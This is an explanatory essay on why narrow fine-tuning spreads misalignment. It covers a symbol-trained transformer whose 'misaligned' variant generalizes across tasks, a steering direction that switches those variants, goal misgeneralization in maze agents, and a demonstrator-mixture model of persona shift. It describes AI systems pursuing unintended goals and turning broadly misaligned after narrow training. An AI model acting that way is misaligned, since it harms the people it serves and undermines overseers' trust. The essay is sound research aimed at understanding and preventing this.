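Askin and colleagues trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, only on symbols generated by a computer program. Further training on one narrow kind of answer then changed the network's answers in situations this training had not covered. Characters learned from human text can't explain the change, because the network was never trained on human text. But the change was also much simpler than a change of character, because of how the program generates its data. The experiment is part of a wider study of language models, now titled *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer*.

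### How the program makes an example

The data are built from hidden units that Askin and colleagues call steps, which correspond to ideas in ordinary text. The smaller of their two artificial worlds has 48 steps. The network receives only short strings of two to five tokens, never the steps themselves. Each step has its own grammar, a set of rewriting rules that produces its strings. A simple grammar might turn the start symbol S into "k A" or "m r", and A into "m k" or "r k k", which allows three strings: k m k, k r k k and m r. The program draws a new string each time a step occurs, much as people put the same idea in different words.

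A domain corresponds to a topic such as medicine. It has 16 of the steps, with arrows between them, and each arrow has a probability. To make an input, the program takes a random walk of three to six steps along the arrows. Three of the five domains are altered copies of a reference domain that keep 13, 10 or 7 of its steps, and another is independent of it. Askin and colleagues measure the similarity of domains a and b as

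sim(a, b) = 1 − ‖Tₐ − T_b‖₁ / (‖Tₐ‖₁ + ‖T_b‖₁),

where T is a domain's table of transition probabilities and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values in a table. The four other domains have similarities to the reference domain of 0.63, 0.25, 0.09 and about 0.01.

A task is a rule for picking the answer from the walk, and each task has two versions of its rule. Suppose that a walk visits steps 7, 2, 7 and 9 (the numbers and letters in this example are invented) and that the task concerns repetition. Variant 1 of the answer is the first step that occurs only once, which is step 2. Variant 2 is the first step that occurs more than once, which is step 7. The input starts with a string that identifies the task, here "q f", and continues with one string for each step of the walk:

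q f | k m k | b t | m r | p d p

The bars are only for the reader. The network receives an unbroken run of tokens, followed by markers for the end of the input and the start of the answer. A variant-1 answer is a new string for step 2, such as "t b d", and a variant-2 answer is a new string for step 7, such as "k r k k". A closing string reserved for the task follows either answer. To answer correctly, the network has to learn that "k m k" and "m r" come from the same step, although nothing in the data labels them that way.

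### Three rounds of training

The network has the GPT-2 small architecture, with about 124 million parameters, and started from random weights. In the first round of training, which corresponds to pretraining, it learned from examples of all 30 combinations of domain and task (called cells). Of these examples, 40% had variant-1 answers and 60% had variant-2 answers, so the network learned to produce both.

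The second round, which corresponds to safety training, used 120,000 examples from all 30 cells, always with variant-1 answers. Afterwards, the network gave variant 1 at least 88% of the time in every cell. The third round, the narrow fine-tuning, used variant-2 answers from a single cell. It lasted ten updates of 16 examples each, or at most 160 examples, compared with 6,000 in the insecure-code experiment.

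Askin and colleagues tested the network on 100 to 130 new inputs per cell and counted each answer as variant 1, variant 2 or incoherent. Their measure of spread is

Δv₂ = variant-2 rate after the third round − variant-2 rate after the second,

in percentage points. With so few inputs per cell, chance alone can move a rate by several points.

### Spread across domains and tasks

When the third round used the repetition task in the reference domain, the variant-2 rate on that task rose by 84 to 93 points in all five domains, including the unrelated one. Incoherent answers stayed close to zero, so the network had not lost skill.

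The spread across domains is less surprising given the rule for the repetition task. The rule depends on counts and positions, whichever steps appear in the walk, so the network can use the same computation in every domain. If it does, fine-tuning that changes this computation in one domain will also change it in the others.

Spread to other tasks was uneven:

| Task | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Rise in variant-2 rate (points) |
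|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (fine-tuned) | First step that occurs once | First step that occurs more than once | 84 to 93 |
| Frequency | Most frequent step | Least frequent step | 59 to 78 |
| First or last | Last step | First step | 28 to 39 |
| Second or second-to-last | Second and last steps | Second-to-last and first steps | 11 to 21 |
| Ends or middle | First and last steps | Middle step | 11 to 21 |
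| Majority | Step that fills over half the walk | First other step | About 0 |

Askin and colleagues attribute the large effects on the frequency and first-or-last tasks to a shared method, selecting a step by its count or position. But the majority task also requires counting, and results on it didn't change at all.

The rules for special cases make this result more surprising. A walk never stays on the same step twice in a row, so no step can fill more than half of a walk of four or six steps. When there is no majority, the answer is the last step in variant 1 of the majority task and the first step in variant 2, as in the first-or-last task. The two tasks therefore have the same pair of answers for at least half of their inputs, yet fine-tuning substantially changed one and left the other unchanged. The similarity of two rules is evidently a poor guide to how the network computes them.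 The distance between tasks in the network's activations, which Li and colleagues used to predict spread in language models, might be a better guide.

The first-or-last task also helps to rule out the possibility that the network had only picked up a habit of answering with the last step. Many walks contain no repeated step, and for these the repetition task has variant 1 as the first step and variant 2 as the last. On the first-or-last task the last step is variant 1, so the habit would not have made variant 2 more common there, yet variant 2 did become more common. If the network had applied the whole repetition rule to this task, it would sometimes have named a step from the middle of the walk, which would count as incoherent, but incoherent answers stayed rare. The network seems to have learned something closer to "give the other answer", but inconsistently, since it still gave variant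 1 on roughly half or more of the first-or-last inputs.

The second, larger world has 64 steps and 12 tasks, and it varies the similarity of tasks in a controlled way. Four of its tasks each divide the steps into two sets of 32. Variant 1 is the first step of the walk from one set, and variant 2 is the first from the other. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned the network on variant 2 of one such task in one domain. The effect remained substantial in other domains but fell sharply on the other three tasks, even in similar domains. They found the same pattern in language models, where misalignment spread more evenly across topics than across tasks such as advice and summarization.

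In the larger world, though, the decline across tasks could arise because the network simply kept choosing the steps it had just learned to choose. In the task most similar to the fine-tuned one, 56 of the 64 steps are on the same side of the division as in the fine-tuned task, so this habit would give variant 2 on most inputs. In the least similar task, only 32 are, the same as for two unrelated divisions, so the habit would favor neither variant. The smaller world therefore provides better evidence of a switch between variants.

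The effects of fine-tuning also spread more strongly to other domains for tasks that the network had learned well than for tasks it had learned less reliably. Harder tasks changed less in the fine-tuned domain too, but a weaker trend remained after Askin and colleagues allowed for that. They suggest that a network may handle a well-learned task with one computation for all domains and a poorly learned task with a separate one for each. If this also holds for agents, a clumsy agent could show little spillover only because it has not yet learned a general way of doing its task. However, the experiment shows that spillover doesn't require a network that is large by current standards.

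### A direction that switches variants

Askin and colleagues looked for a common control over the choice of variant by comparing the network's activations before and after the third round on 500 inputs from the fine-tuned cell. They found the direction that accounted for most of the difference and added it to the activations of the network from before that round. When they added it at five times the size of the shift caused by fine-tuning, variant-1 answers fell from 96% to 23% across all 30 cells, and variant-2 answers replaced nearly all of those lost.

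The symbol network never learned any personas, yet it has a direction that affects its "misaligned" answers about as strongly as the toxic persona feature affects GPT-4o's. So when a steering experiment on a language model finds a direction with such an effect, the effect by itself is not evidence that the direction represents a character.

Undoing the change was harder. When Askin and colleagues subtracted three times the shift from the fine-tuned network, variant-2 answers fell only from 42% to 32%. Nadaf similarly found that deleting a language model's persona subspace after fine-tuning removed only about a third of the misalignment. This asymmetry apparently doesn't depend on characters either.

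It is unclear why a single switch would control the variants of different tasks. The first round does not link them, because the program mixes the variants example by example, so a variant-2 answer on a repetition problem is no evidence that the next problem will also have one. The second round links them by suppressing variant 2 in every cell at once. The network may have learned to do this partly through a single switch that favors variant 1, and ten updates in one cell may have been enough to push it back.

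Experimenters could test this explanation by changing the second round to train the transformer toward variant 1 on half of the tasks and toward variant 2 on the other half. If narrow fine-tuning works by reversing the second round, it should move each task toward whichever variant the second round suppressed for that task.

Research on fine-tuning makes such a reversal plausible. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) found that fine-tuning rarely changes a network's underlying abilities. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" over them, and a few further updates can bring the old abilities back. But the symbol network can't simply have lost its wrapper and returned to its state after the first round, because it would then have given variant 2 about 60% of the time on every task. The rate was instead 84% to 93% on the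 repetition task and barely changed on the majority task.

### How much variant 2 the network saw in pretraining

In the larger world, Askin and colleagues also varied the share of variant-2 answers in the first round of training, from 32.5% to 100%. They then gave all the networks the same second round and fine-tuned each on variant 2 in one cell. For the first-or-last task, the easiest in that world, the networks' variant-2 rate outside the fine-tuned cell was 15% to 18% regardless of the first-round share. For the hardest task, which asks for all the steps in a walk that belong to one of two sets, the rate rose with that share, from about 7% to about 15%.

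Stronger fine-tuning in the original cell doesn't explain the rise, because the variant-2 rate elsewhere also rose as a share of the rate in that cell, from 20% to 37%. Askin and colleagues suggest that pretraining must include variant 2 of a hard task for a network to form the internal representations through which fine-tuning can spread.

They describe these rates as cross-domain spread, but the average covers the 95 other cells, only seven of which involve the fine-tuned task. If variant 2 had taken over completely in those seven cells and appeared nowhere else, the average would have been 7.4%. The rates therefore mostly reflect results on other tasks.

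They are also raw rates, not changes from the variant-2 rate before fine-tuning. A network that saw only variant 2 in its first round might have kept giving it occasionally after the second round, which would look like spread. The results for the easy task make this less likely to be the whole explanation. Both sets of fine-tuning runs started from the same networks and covered almost the same cells, so leftover variant-2 answers should have raised the averages for both tasks, but only the hard task's average rose.

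Every network in the experiment saw some variant-2 answers in its first round. A network that saw none would be the most useful comparison for the debate about language models, where the main claim is that narrow fine-tuning draws on something the model learned earlier. After fine-tuning on variant 2 of one task, such a network might give variant-2 answers for that task in other domains, since it could reuse the new rule. Variant-2 answers on other tasks would be much harder to explain, because the network would never have seen them.

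### Adding sources with consistent habits

Neither variant is more correct or more harmful than the other. If Askin and colleagues had swapped the labels, the same procedure would have counted variant 1 as misaligned. The experiment shows spillover from a narrow change, which supports the shared-computation account, but it can't show whether vices would spread together because the data contain nothing like a vice.

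The data also contain nothing like an author, because no source with consistent habits persists from one example to the next. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. The definition doesn't require the speaker to be human, so a computer program could supply such speakers, but the symbol data have none.

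An older experiment with artificial arithmetic shows how much such sources can matter. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers from scratch on equations from several artificial agents. Each operator had two meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers chose one at random to be the "true" one. In one dataset, agents A and B nearly always used the true meaning of all four operators, and agent C nearly always used the false one. In the other, each of the three was truthful about only two operators, with little overlap between agents.

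Both datasets included four more agents, whose equations used only three of the operators. Joshi and colleagues tested the network's predictions for these agents on the fourth operator. With the first dataset, it predicted true answers for the agent that had been truthful so far and false answers for the one that had not. With the second, there was no clear pattern. The network even predicted false answers for the most truthful of the four, probably because the most similar agent seen with all four operators was untruthful on that one. Whether a habit carried over to a new operator thus depended on whether agents' habits were correlated across operators in the training data.

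Joshi and colleagues also found that probes could read both the true and the false answer from the network's activations, whichever kind of agent the equation came from. The network seems to compute both answers and then select one. If the symbol network does the same with its two variants, that would help explain why ten updates were enough, since the updates would only have had to change which answer it selected.

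The arithmetic experiment did not test narrow fine-tuning. Each equation also began with a token that named its agent, so the network didn't have to infer which agent was producing it. Such a token isn't necessary, however. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) used synthetic documents that each had a single hidden concept, which the network had to infer from the earlier part of the document.

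Together, these two methods suggest a way to use the symbol data to test for disposition clusters. Each document in the first round would contain many problems answered by one unnamed source. Each source would have its own tendency to give variant 2 on each task, and these tendencies would be correlated across some tasks but not others. For example, sources that usually gave variant 2 on the repetition task could also do so on the majority task, while their answers on the frequency task would be unrelated.

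This grouping would be the opposite of what Askin and colleagues observed, where fine-tuning on the repetition task strongly affected the frequency task but left the majority task unchanged. If the majority task now changed too, the network would probably have generalized through the habits of its sources. If only the frequency task changed, as before, similar computation would better explain the result. A control network should receive the same problems and answers, shuffled between documents so that no source is consistent. This would show how much spread the second round causes by suppressing variant 2 everywhere.

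Even if the majority task changed, the result would be a cluster of arbitrary habits. A cluster could be harmful only if the choice between variants had consequences, such as a loss for another agent, and that requires an environment in which the network can act.

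## Maze agents trained on one goal and then another

Researchers can train maze-navigating agents without any text or human demonstrations. Training such an agent toward one goal also predictably changes which unfamiliar objects it pursues. But the existing experiments only measure which object an agent goes to, so they can't show whether several harmful dispositions would spread together.

### Agents that learn the wrong goal

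The earliest experiments of this kind, reported by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used reinforcement learning to train agents on simple video games, without any fine-tuning. In CoinRun, an agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which in training always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin experiment to illustrate one way misalignment can arise.

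The reward in CoinRun was correct, but running to the right and getting the coin earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward couldn't favor one goal over the other. Similarly, Evans points out that training on insecure code never penalizes a model for being malicious in general. Goal misgeneralization, however, can follow from entirely harmless training.

Including training levels in which the two goals require different behavior can remove the ambiguity. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, found that such a small share isn't always enough. They built three maze games, each with an intended goal and a substitute that usually led to the same behavior. With ordinary training, agents pursued the substitute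 unless levels that distinguished the two goals made up at least about 10% of training in two of the games and 1% in the third.

Training levels that distinguish the two goals may have no effect if they are rare. Suppose scores in every level range from 0 to 1, and a share α of the training levels distinguishes the goals. An agent that always pursues the substitute goal then falls short of the best possible average score by at most α. If training only gets within ε of that average, it may leave the substitute goal in place whenever α ≤ ε. In narrow fine-tuning, α is often zero because all the examples come from one kind of situation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues got better results by selecting the levels in which the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score, though this did not work in every case.

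An agent can pursue the wrong goal even when it observes that it is losing reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) studied an agent that had to visit colored spheres in a hidden order. During training, it could follow a bot that knew the order. When they replaced this bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still followed it, even though it could observe the negative rewards it was accumulating. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of skill. Their definition of goal misgeneralization requires only that behavior fits some unintended goal, whether or not the network represents that goal internally, so it can be applied to agents that can't describe themselves.

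Langosco and colleagues made the distinction between lost skill and a wrong goal more exact. They compared how well an agent's path fits the hypothesis that it is heading for some goal with how well it fits the hypothesis that it is following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid world, the probability that the agent was heading for a goal was 0.9999 for a path to the wrong place and 0.07 for the path of an agent that had lost its way. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, but a test for spillover could use the same idea to rule out incompetence.

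### A second round of training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how a second round of training, comparable to fine-tuning, affects maze agents. Their agents receive an image of an 8-by-8 maze and move up, down, left or right. Reaching the goal object gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while each move that doesn't reach it gives a reward of −0.1. The episode also ends after 200 moves. The goal is black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring, which gives 12 possible goals.

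Brown and Young trained one agent from random weights for each goal. They then copied each agent eight times and trained every copy toward a different red or black goal. They left out blue goals because the results would have largely repeated those for red. Each round of training lasted 3 million steps. The main analysis covers 108 agents, of which 12 had one round and 96 had two.

These agents had only encountered one object at a time. For the tests, Brown and Young put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if any. They added a new color, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. The resulting 24 objects form 276 pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with every pair. An agent's "preference" for an object means only that the agent reaches that object first more often.

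### Testing whether the choices are coherent

An agent trained on single objects might behave haphazardly when it encounters two. Brown and Young tested whether each agent's choices instead fit a single set of scores, using the formula behind chess ratings. If objects A and B have scores s_A and s_B, then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

Suppose a red cross has a score of 1.8, a blue cross 0.4 and a green ring 0 (the numbers are invented). The agent should then choose the red cross over the blue cross about 80% of the time, and the blue cross over the green ring about 60% of the time. These two rates imply that it chooses the red cross over the green ring about 86% of the time. If it mostly chose the green ring instead, no set of scores could fit all three results.

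For each agent, Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted which object it would choose more often in the remaining quarter. The predictions were correct for 89.73% of these pairs, not counting near-ties. This figure also includes 190 agents whose training mazes sometimes contained a second object that earned no reward.

This result is informative because the training did not require the agents to rank unfamiliar objects consistently. But a network would also be coherent in this sense if it simply responded more strongly to some colors and shapes than others and moved toward the object with the strongest response. The scores show that the agents have stable tendencies, which a test for spillover needs, but not that they plan or want anything.

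### What carried over to new objects

Brown and Young measured how strongly an agent pursues a feature, such as redness, by averaging its scores for all objects with that feature. Shape usually affected choices more than color did. Crosses had the strongest effect. Black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls are also black. An agent trained to reach red crosses later pursued crosses more than red objects, whereas one trained to reach red diamonds mainly pursued red objects.

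Agents retrained on a new goal kept pursuing features of the old one. For example, an agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly pursued blue objects and diamonds. Across the two-stage agents, features that belonged only to the first goal scored much higher than they did in comparable agents whose first goal lacked them. A developer who tested a retrained agent only on its new goal would miss these older tendencies.

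When the two goals shared a feature, the second round of training strengthened the agent's pursuit of that feature, and the agent learned less about the new one. For example, an agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses pursued red objects more strongly than before, but pursued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. The order of the goals therefore mattered when they shared a feature, but Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had no feature in common.

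### Predicting choices from an agent's training

Brown and Young also developed latent policy gradients, a method for predicting an agent's choices from its training history alone. It simulates how training changes ten numbers, w, rather than the network's 4.8 million parameters.

The method describes each object by a list φ of ten zeros and ones, with a one for its color and a one for its shape. The value of an object is

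v = φ · Sw,

where S is a table that controls how quickly the simulated agent learns about each feature and how learning about one feature affects the others. If the goal is the only object in the maze, the predicted probability of reaching it is p = 1 / (1 + e^−v). The simulation then changes w in 100 small steps, each in the direction that most increases

J = p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

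The first term increases as the agent becomes more likely to reach the goal. The second is an entropy term, which is largest at p = 0.5 and so keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. Its weight is τ. A second round of training starts from the values of w that the first round produced. In a test with objects A and B, the predicted probability of choosing A is

e^v_A / (e^v_A + e^v_B + 1),

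where the 1 represents reaching neither object. The table S, the weight τ and the starting value of w contain 57 adjustable numbers in total. Brown and Young fitted them to the observed choices and used the same 57 numbers for every agent.

In the simulation, J stops increasing once the goal's value reaches 1/τ. Training therefore adds only as much value as the goal still lacks, which accounts for the main findings. Suppose 1/τ is 2 and all features start at 0. Suppose also that the agent learns about all features equally fast, with no effects between them. Training on red diamonds brings "red" and "diamond" to 1 each. A red cross then already has a value of 1, so training on red crosses adds only 0.5 to "red" and 0.5 to "cross". Without the earlier training on red diamonds, "cross" would have reached 1.

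In the reverse order, "cross" would end at 1 and "diamond" at 0.5. If the first goal had been a blue diamond, which shares nothing with a red cross, all four features would end at 1 in either order. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that has learned that a light signals food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light. Brown and Young partly based their method on a 1972 model of this kind of learning.

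The method also predicts spillover. In mazes with only one object, if training raises the value of the goal φ by an amount Δ, the value of another object φ′ changes by

Δ (φ′ · SSᵀφ) / (φ · SSᵀφ).

The numerator is the dot product of Sᵀφ and Sᵀφ′, the gradients of the two objects' values with respect to w. The shared-computation account relies on the same kind of quantity, so latent policy gradients are in effect a small, testable version of it. In the fitted SSᵀ, the entry is 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 1.6 for black. Other entries imply that learning to pursue diamonds makes circles more attractive, although no agent had circles as a goal, and that learning to pursue crosses makes rings less attractive.

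Brown and Young compared the full method with simpler versions. Error here means the divergence between predicted and observed choice probabilities, which is zero for perfect predictions.

| Version | Error for held-out training histories | Correct predictions of the preferred object |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.153 | 87.7% |
| Ignores the order of the two rounds | 0.155 | 87.1% |
| No effects between features | 0.179 | 84.2% |
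| Uses only the last round | 0.207 | 77.3% |
| Gives all outcomes equal probability | 0.368 | None |

The percentages come from the agents used for fitting. The full method's error was almost the same for those agents (0.151) as for held-out training histories, so overfitting probably contributed little. When Brown and Young compared only the relative rates of reaching the two objects, ignoring how often the agent reached neither, accuracy fell from 87.71% to 79.03%. The lower figure probably includes more pairs in which the agent rarely reached either object.

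Ignoring the first round of training makes the predictions much worse, which confirms that it matters. The order of the rounds matters less overall, though it has a large effect on some agents. In a more demanding test, Brown and Young fitted the method only to agents with one round of training and used it to predict the choices of agents with two. The error was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for equal probabilities, so they could forecast the effects of further training to a useful extent without having observed any agent that had received it.

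### How far chance determines the results

Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history, and maze agents can differ substantially by chance. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in one maze to reach a yellow line, then had them choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for color over shape, the opposite of what Brown and Young found.

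*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) examined this preference by training more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. Digital images store red, green and blue separately, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can therefore detect a yellow line through either the red or the green channel, and which one it learns to use depends largely on chance. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a green line, many agents preferred the gem and many others preferred the line, although their training differed only in the random seed. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one competent agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

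Brown and Young avoided this ambiguity by using colors that occupy at most one channel. Their averages over many agents are also more reliable than their individual examples. However, the eight two-stage agents that share a first goal are copies of one network, so the main analysis includes only 12 independently trained networks. Any quirk in one of these networks could recur in its eight copies. Repeating the first round of training with several random seeds would show which tendencies are reliable.

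### Finding goals inside the network

Researchers can also study an agent's goals through its activations, without using language. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese near the top-right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes toward the corner. Its choice depended partly on distance. A simple formula based on three distances correctly predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for a baseline that always predicted it would.

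Mini and colleagues found 11 channels in the middle of the network that track the location of the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with those from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else. In 40% of mazes, this changed the agent's most likely move at the point where the two routes diverged, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Changing just one of 32,768 activations could often redirect the agent to another part of the maze, though not to every part.

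Such methods don't always work. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports little success in using probes to redirect an agent in Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, but fine-tuning located small sets of parameters that determine which rewards the agent maximizes. A network's estimate of future reward can also fail to match the agent's behavior. In CoinRun, this estimate was highest beside the wall at the end of the level, but when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 episodes in which it got that far. A probe that read only the reward estimate would have been misleading about where the agent was heading.

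Combining these methods with two-stage training would test the shared-computation account more directly. An experimenter could find the channels that attract an agent to red diamonds, then train the agent to reach red crosses and check whether the same channels now attract it to red objects in general. Brown and Young did not examine their agents' activations.

### How close the analogy is

Brown and Young's results support part of the shared-computation account. Further training toward one goal changed how agents chose between objects they had never encountered, and the changes formed a coherent pattern that no one had specified. As with the symbol network, neither personas learned from text nor the habits of demonstrators can explain this.

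The spillover mostly followed visible features that the training and test objects shared. In emergent misalignment, insecure code and praise for dictators share no such obvious feature. The closest equivalent in the mazes is the link between diamonds and circles, which probably arises because the two shapes look similar in a small image. The network's design and the way the objects are drawn could explain that link, but a link between harmful acts would need another explanation.

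The training also differed from that of a language model. The first round had a single goal and lasted as long as the second, so the agents had no broad pretraining in which connections between many behaviors could form. Each maze contained only one agent, so there was no one to harm or deceive. Brown and Young could therefore measure an attraction to red objects, but not whether selfishness and deception increase together, as linked traits do in studies of animal personality.

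In a closer analog, an agent would first train on many tasks, some of which let it help or obstruct another agent. A short second round of training would then reward one harmful act, such as blocking a partner's path. An experimenter could fit a table like SSᵀ, with dispositions in place of colors and shapes, and look for large positive entries linking blocking to other harmful acts, such as taking a partner's food. Agents trained only by reward would have to learn such links from the structure of their tasks, whereas agents trained by imitation might also learn them from the people they imitate.

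## How an imitating agent can learn who it is imitating

People drive and play games in different styles, and each person's style is fairly stable. A policy cloned from many people can therefore predict their actions better if it infers what sort of person is acting. To do this, it would need a demonstrator variable, a hidden quantity that represents who is acting or in what style. Such a variable could have the same role as the persona in the character account, without any text. The argument that narrow fine-tuning would shift this variable is still theoretical, but it is precise enough to determine which policies and data it applies to.

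### The policy as a mixture

Suppose that several demonstrators recorded the training data and that each episode comes from only one of them. Let h be the history, meaning everything the policy has received so far in the episode, including the current observation. The best possible prediction of the next action a is

π(a | h) = Σₖ P(k | h) πₖ(a | h),

where πₖ is the way demonstrator k acts and P(k | h) is the probability, given the history, that k is the one acting. The data don't need to name the demonstrators. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, an optimal sequence model approximates predictions of this kind without explicitly applying Bayes' rule. Training on the mixture builds the inference into the network's ordinary computation.

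For example, let 10% of driving episodes come from an aggressive driver and the rest from a calm one (all the driving numbers here are invented). The policy then receives a history with three moves, such as tailgating, cutting in and braking late, each four times as likely from the aggressive driver. The odds that this driver is acting start at 1 to 9 and become

(1 × 4 × 4 × 4) : 9 = 64 : 9,

which is a probability of 64/73, or about 88%. One such move would give 31%, and two would give 64%. The calculation assumes that a driver's moves are independent of one another once the driver is known.

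The inference also changes predictions about situations unrelated to the three moves. If the aggressive driver blocks merging cars half the time and the calm one 5% of the time, the predicted rate of blocking rises from 9.5% to 44%.

A policy cloned from mixed demonstrations can perform much worse than the demonstrators when it can't tell which of them is acting. In *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020) formulated the same mixture for a policy that receives only the current state. Such a policy in effect samples a new demonstrator at every step. They trained two experts to cross a small grid in ways that were deliberately hard to clone. With one point deducted per step, the experts scored −15.27 on average and their clone scored −45.18.

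*Learning a Multi-Modal Policy via Imitating Demonstrations with Mixed Behaviors* (Hsiao, Kuo and Sun, 2019) adds a hidden category to the imitating policy. The category stays the same throughout an episode, and the method learns the categories without labels. On demonstrations of a robot arm reaching for one of four targets, ordinary behavioral cloning succeeded 33.25% of the time, mostly at a single target. With the hidden category, the success rate was 98%.

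A policy can also work without an explicit category if it receives enough history. Shafiullah, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Behavior Transformers*, trained transformers on mixed demonstrations with and without history. Without it, performance fell to 65% of its level with history in simulated driving, 88% in a simulated kitchen and 95% in a block-pushing task. In most of these experiments, the demonstrations differed in their goals or routes, such as which target to reach or which way to turn. To resemble a persona, a demonstrator variable would have to represent habits that a person keeps across tasks.

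### Inference within an episode

The 88% probability in the driving example lasts only as long as the history does. It returns to 10% when a new episode begins, because the network's weights have not changed. Fine-tuning does change the weights, so a test for spillover has to distinguish a lasting change from an inference the policy makes anew in each episode.

The distinction is harder to make when the policy itself is acting, since its own moves become part of the history. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe the problem with two boxes, one of which contains a prize. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that imitates the expert without this knowledge picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, because in its training data the chosen box always contained the prize. Let θ be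 the hidden fact, a the action and o what follows. The model updates its beliefs according to

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a),

but it should leave out the middle factor, P(a | θ), when it chose the action itself.

The same error is less serious when the hidden quantity is a style. A policy that happens to cut in early in an episode will treat this as a sign of the aggressive driver and become more likely to tailgate, which makes its behavior consistent within the episode. If it imitates the mixture perfectly, about 10% of its episodes will be aggressive, as in the data. A single aggressive episode after fine-tuning would therefore be weak evidence that fine-tuning had changed the policy. Experimenters would need to compare the share of aggressive episodes before and after fine-tuning, over many fresh starts.

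Swamy (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, found that policies trained only on recorded data performed worse on several control tasks when given the history. They treated their own early mistakes as the expert's choices. Methods that also trained on the learner's own attempts were able to use the history to identify the hidden context. Bad behavior in a cloned policy with a long memory may therefore come from its own accumulated errors.

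### How fine-tuning could raise one demonstrator everywhere

In the simplest model of fine-tuning, the policy starts every episode with the same weight wₖ for each demonstrator. Adjustable scores zₖ set these weights through a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into probabilities:

wₖ = e^zₖ / Σⱼ e^zⱼ.

Let pₖ be the probability that demonstrator k would produce the actions in a fine-tuning episode. Training increases log Σₖ wₖpₖ. A small increase in zᵢ changes wᵢ at the rate wᵢ(1 − wᵢ) and every other weight wₖ at the rate −wₖwᵢ. The gradient for zᵢ is therefore

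(wᵢpᵢ / Σₖ wₖpₖ) − wᵢ = rᵢ − wᵢ,

where rᵢ is the posterior, the probability of demonstrator i after taking the episode into account. Training raises a demonstrator's score whenever the episode makes that demonstrator more probable than before.

For an episode with the three aggressive moves, the gradient for the aggressive driver is 0.88 − 0.10 = 0.78. One gradient step of size 1 would raise this driver's weight from 10% to about 34%. More such episodes would keep raising it toward 100%, because the posterior always exceeds the weight when that driver is more likely to make these moves than the others are. The policy uses these weights at the start of every episode, so training on aggression in one place would make it more aggressive everywhere.

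If both drivers are equally likely to produce an episode, that episode leaves the weights unchanged. Similarly, insecure code is little evidence of malice when a user has asked for it. Nadaf calls the corresponding explanation of emergent misalignment the inference account.

Fine-tuning by reward could have a similar effect. In *Learning to Act without Actions*, Schmidt and Jiang (2023) trained policies on videos of games with no record of the buttons pressed. They point out that web videos mix players with different skills and goals, and that training with a reward can bring out the behavior of the players who best fit that reward. Their experiments used recordings of expert play, so they didn't test this on a mixture.

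### Changing one demonstrator instead

Training can fit the same examples by changing how a demonstrator acts in one situation. The calm driver could learn to ram cars at a particular junction and remain calm everywhere else. If θₖ stands for the parameters that control demonstrator k's conduct, their gradient is

rₖ × ∂ log pₖ / ∂θₖ.

The posterior also determines whose conduct training changes. When an example contains three aggressive moves, the calm driver's posterior probability is only 12%, so training changes this driver's conduct slowly. With only one such move, the probability is 69%, and a local change is much easier. This suggests that fine-tuning on examples with several revealing actions should produce more spillover than fine-tuning on examples with one.

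Each solution also reduces the pressure toward the other. Once the calm driver rams cars at the junction as often as the aggressive one does, ramming there is no longer evidence about who is driving, and the weights stop changing. Once the aggressive driver's weight is close to 100%, further examples hardly affect the calm driver. The outcome depends on which change happens faster. The formulas can't predict which will be faster in a real network, which has no separate list of weights and may store a style and a local habit in overlapping parameters.

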